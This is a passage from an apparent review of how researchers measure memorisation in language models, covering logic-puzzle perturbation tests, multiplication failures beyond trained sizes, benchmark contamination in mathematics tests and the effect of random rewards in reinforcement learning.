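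György and colleagues acknowledge that exactness is hard to verify, since even this comparison task has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs. The second generator and the balanced test set each revealed a large failure without examining the network's weights, but neither would likely have caught the error in the comparison task, because pairs of equal numbers would be extremely rare even in a test split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers.

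## Language models on logic puzzles and multiplication: measuring memorisation when the training data are large or unknown

A large language model may have been trained on the held-out examples that researchers use to test it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model for mathematics, could complete the text of more than half the problems in a standard test when given only the first 60% of each. In pretraining, developers train such models on large amounts of web text that can include published tests and their solutions, and they seldom release the data. Without the data, outside researchers can't calculate a model's training accuracy or confirm that the data didn't include a given test.

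A small accuracy gap is ambiguous when the training data are unknown. Suppose a model gets 90% of one set of puzzles right after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) and 88% of a held-out set. It may have learned to solve the puzzles, or its pretraining data may have included both sets, which researchers call contamination. Researchers can count the answers leaked through mirror pairs in an addition table, but they can't count leaked answers when the training set is unknown. In a critique of how researchers evaluate language models, *Finding Memo* argues that a high score may then reflect recall.

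When the training data are large or unknown, researchers can still measure memorisation on tasks with an exact rule, because a program can generate new examples and their answers at any time. It can also make a small change to an old example and work out the new answer.

### Changing a puzzle that the model has solved

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver claims that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead claims that both are knights, the only consistent answer is that they both are. A model that had only memorised the first answer would get the changed puzzle wrong.

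The puzzles had two to eight people, and an answer counted only if every role was right. Guessing each role at random succeeds 25% of the time with two people and 0.4% of the time with eight. Of the 11 models that Xie and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, none got more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person puzzles right. The models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

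Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama3-8B for up to 100 epochs and GPT-4o-mini for five. They trained a separate copy of each model for each number of people in the puzzle, using 1,000 puzzles (200 for two people), and tested it on 100 others. They trained some copies on only puzzles and answers, and others on worked reasoning as well. GPT-4o-mini reached nearly 100% training accuracy on three-person and five-person puzzles with either kind of data. Llama3-8B had more trouble learning from the worked reasoning.

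To measure how much of this accuracy came from memorisation, Xie and colleagues changed one statement, or one part of a statement, in each puzzle and tested the models again. Their score is

memorisation score = accuracy × share of solved puzzles that fail when changed.

Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles but only 360 of those 900 after the change. Its score is its accuracy, 0.9, multiplied by the share of solved puzzles it then fails, 0.6. The result is 0.54, meaning that the model solves 54% of all the puzzles only in their original form. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Scores were lower on the harder test puzzles than on training puzzles of the same size.

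When training accuracy is 100%, the score is 100% minus the accuracy on the changed puzzles. If the changed puzzles are as hard as new test puzzles, the score equals the gap between training and test accuracy. The score is therefore most useful when no clean test set exists, since researchers can change any puzzle, including one the model may have seen in pretraining.

Inconsistent reasoning can also produce a high score. A model that has stored nothing and solves each puzzle with probability p, independently of whether it solved a similar one, would score p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without fine-tuning, scored above 30% on three-person test puzzles, and Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. But their program had only just generated those puzzles, so the model could at most have seen similar ones. With 100 test puzzles, the difference between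 25% and 30% is also about one standard error. Inconsistent reasoning therefore explains the model's score at least as well as memorisation does.

The score also depends on how the puzzle is changed. Giving the people unusual names or reordering their statements led to lower scores than changing the logic, so the fine-tuned models had not just stored the wording. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 80%. They suggest that the model still associates knights with honesty despite the new definition, which is a different fault from storing the answers to particular puzzles.

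### Memorisation and generalisation rising together

During fine-tuning, the memorisation score on training puzzles and the accuracy on test puzzles both rose. At the same time, the share of GPT-4o-mini's solved training puzzles that failed when changed tended to fall. An invented example shows how all three can happen:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles solved | 40% | 95% |
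| Share of those that fail when changed | 80% | 60% |
| Memorisation score | 32% | 57% |
| Solved in both forms | 8% | 38% |

The score rises because the model solves many more puzzles, including more that it solves in both forms. A rising memorisation score is therefore not evidence that recall is replacing reasoning. Small networks trained on wrong labels also memorised and generalised together, as did Du and colleagues' four-digit addition transformer.

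The best evidence of generalisation is that fine-tuning on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles. When trained on the answers without worked reasoning, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with about 1% before. Memorised answers cannot explain this improvement, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned shortcuts that solve only some kinds of puzzle. Training on worked reasoning usually gave higher accuracy, but on two-person puzzles the model sometimes repeated assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion.

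Two further experiments are weaker evidence. In the first, Xie and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the fine-tuned Llama3-8B to separate 200 true statements about a puzzle from 200 false ones. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in the middle layers, but they measured it on the same 400 statements they had used to fit the classifier. Llama3-8B represents each statement with 4,096 numbers per layer, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 400 statements, whatever their labels. The same procedure usually gave less than 90% on the model before fine-tuning, and this comparison is the useful result.

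In the second experiment, every training answer was wrong, yet Llama3-8B improved on test puzzles. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct in the wrong answers. But their program flipped a random number of roles, from one to all of them, so on average 60% of the roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong. A model that learned the more frequent label would tend to call knights knaves. Some of the improvement may instead come from learning to state a role for every person in the required format. GPT-4o-mini, which was better at the puzzles before training, improved when at most half the answers were wrong but not when all of them were.

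### Multiplication beyond the trained sizes

Another way to rule out recall is to test a model on larger problems than those it was trained on. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication questions and answers. They generated about 1.8 million products, including every product of two three-digit numbers and every product of a four-digit and a two-digit number. They held out 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Accuracy was nearly perfect on held-out products of the sizes used in training but fell sharply on larger ones.

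Mirror pairs could have helped only with the trained sizes, because the larger sizes were absent from training. For two three-digit numbers, a random split would put the mirrors of about 80% of the test products in the training set.

Dziri and colleagues also tested whether accuracy would rise late in training on multiplication problems larger than those the model was trained on. They continued fine-tuning for 420,000 steps, or 60 epochs, long after accuracy on the trained sizes had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000. Accuracy on the larger problems did not improve. The run had more steps than the 300,000 in which many transformers learned the sentence-structure rule for questions, but far fewer epochs than the roughly 110,000 of the original division run. It is therefore evidence against a late rise within an affordable budget, but does not rule one out with longer training. Dziri and colleagues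 suspect that multiplication is too difficult for the network to find a well-structured representation.

A second GPT-3 model, trained to write out long multiplication for numbers of up to three digits by two digits, was nearly perfect on those sizes but also failed on larger ones, even after 40 epochs. When it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, possibly of products in the pretraining data. These errors show that the written steps did not fully determine the answers, but the model got few products of this size right, so the percentage may be based on only a small number of cases.

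They also found that the partial calculations needed for a test problem appeared more often in the training data when the model got the problem right. They conclude from this that the model matches familiar pieces of calculation instead of applying a general method. The correlation has another possible cause, because numbers with many zeros and ones produce calculations that are both common and easy.

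Their theoretical argument concerns the accumulation of errors. If a calculation has n steps and each goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of no error is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 85% for the 16 digit products in multiplying two four-digit numbers, and 37% for 100 steps. This calculation applies to any solver with a fixed error rate. It doesn't explain why a network's error rate is high or show that training cannot reduce it.

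### When training accuracy is low too

Some networks cannot multiply numbers of the sizes they were trained on. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL from scratch on about 90 million products of up to four digits by four, and it could not multiply held-out three-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a similar failure in a two-layer transformer trained on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got only about 1% of both the training and the validation products right, and training for 60 epochs did not help, which fits confusion, one of Liu and colleagues' four patterns.

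Accuracy per digit was much higher, at about 81%. The network produced each answer starting from the last digit. It learned the last two digits and the first digit early, and the third from last later, but it never learned the four digits in the middle.

The reason lies in how many input digits each output digit depends on. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Long multiplication can then proceed one column at a time:

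running sum in column k = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1.

In each column, the last digit of the running sum is the output digit, and the rest is carried to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. In the product of two four-digit numbers, column 0 depends on one digit product, but column 3 depends on ten, including those that affect it through carries.

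Dziri and colleagues had already calculated which output digits a network could guess from a few input digits. Their measure is

relative information gain = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the input digits X. For four-digit numbers, the last digits of the two inputs settle the last digit of the answer completely, a gain of 1. The first digits of the inputs give a gain of 0.79 for the first digit of the answer. A network can therefore get the ends of the answer right without doing most of the multiplication, which fits the order in which the network of Bai and colleagues learned its digits.

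Two changes to training solved the problem with the same small design:

| Training | Accuracy on four-by-four products |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | about 1% |
| Written steps, which the researchers gradually removed | 100% |
| Questions and answers, plus an extra loss for predicting the running sum | 99% |

In the second method, the training examples at first contained all the intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues removed eight more symbols of working at each epoch, until the network had to answer directly. Training converged after 13 epochs. In the third method, the examples never contained written steps. A small linear layer had to predict the running sum in each column from the network's attention heads, and its squared error, multiplied by a constant λ, became part of the training loss:

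total loss = usual loss + λ × (average squared error of the predicted running sums).

A network of the same size could represent the solution, so a lack of capacity did not cause the low accuracy. In the successful network, first-layer attention heads attended to pairs of input digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the sequence. The second layer then retrieved the products required for each output digit. In the failed network, changing an early input digit did not affect the middle output digits as it should have.

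Both remedies give the network information about the method that ordinary questions and answers leave out. The tests used only four-digit numbers, so they don't show that either remedy would overcome the failure on larger problems that Dziri and colleagues found. Scale or other differences in training may also matter. Bai and colleagues say that larger networks do not help, since one with 12 layers still scored about 1%, but they cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that reached 95%.

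Researchers also disagree about whether multiplication requires a network to combine distant information. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that the distance comes from writing the digits in a single line. If a grid holds the products of all pairs of digits, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells. The paper's network, which has 321 weights, works this way. On this view, writing out intermediate steps is only a partial remedy, because it gives the network more time to calculate but keeps the digits in a line. However, the grid is a strong hint about the method, so the small network is evidence that a suitable design makes multiplication easy to learn, but not that a network can discover such a design from examples.

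### Completing test problems from memory

For tests in ordinary language, researchers can look for contamination directly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics tests and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
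| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME rows come from the same American competition in successive years. Qwen could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems but none from 2025, which suggests that it recalled the 2024 problems rather than guessed how they continued. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a test is clean than a high rate is that it is contaminated, since a model may have learned from a paraphrase or remember an answer without the exact wording.

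Contamination matters for a puzzling result about reinforcement learning. In the usual method, a model attempts mathematics problems and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Earlier studies found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on standard tests but did little for Llama's, and Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do.

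The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when researchers put each problem into the official chat format than when they left the format out. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it had already reached without the format before training.

To find out whether recall explained the rest, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator for arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, with whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. A new ten-step expression is almost certain to be absent from the pretraining data, even though the model will have seen many of the small calculations inside it. They trained on 700 expressions of a given length and kept 300 for validation. Because the answers often had many decimals, they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. For a model's answer a and a right answer b,

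reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75.

With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Llama also improved only with correct rewards, but it did not surpass the best of 16 attempts by the original Llama.

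Wu and colleagues also propose a mechanism, based on a limit in their training method that stops each update from changing a symbol's probability by more than 20% of its old value. A symbol with a probability of 0.5 can therefore move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it back whenever it leaves that range. For a symbol with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so random rewards only push it back up when it falls below the lower limit. They therefore strengthen any answer to which the model already gives a high probability, including memorised ones. The same would happen to an answer that the model had worked out with confidence, so the mechanism does not by itself show that the answers came from memory.

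Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards. The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, but the comparison with arithmetic is less conclusive about the cause of the gains. MATH-500 and the arithmetic problems differ in problem type, difficulty and the form of the correct reward, as well as in contamination. Measuring the effect of random rewards on new competition problems in the style of MATH-500 would separate contamination from the other differences.
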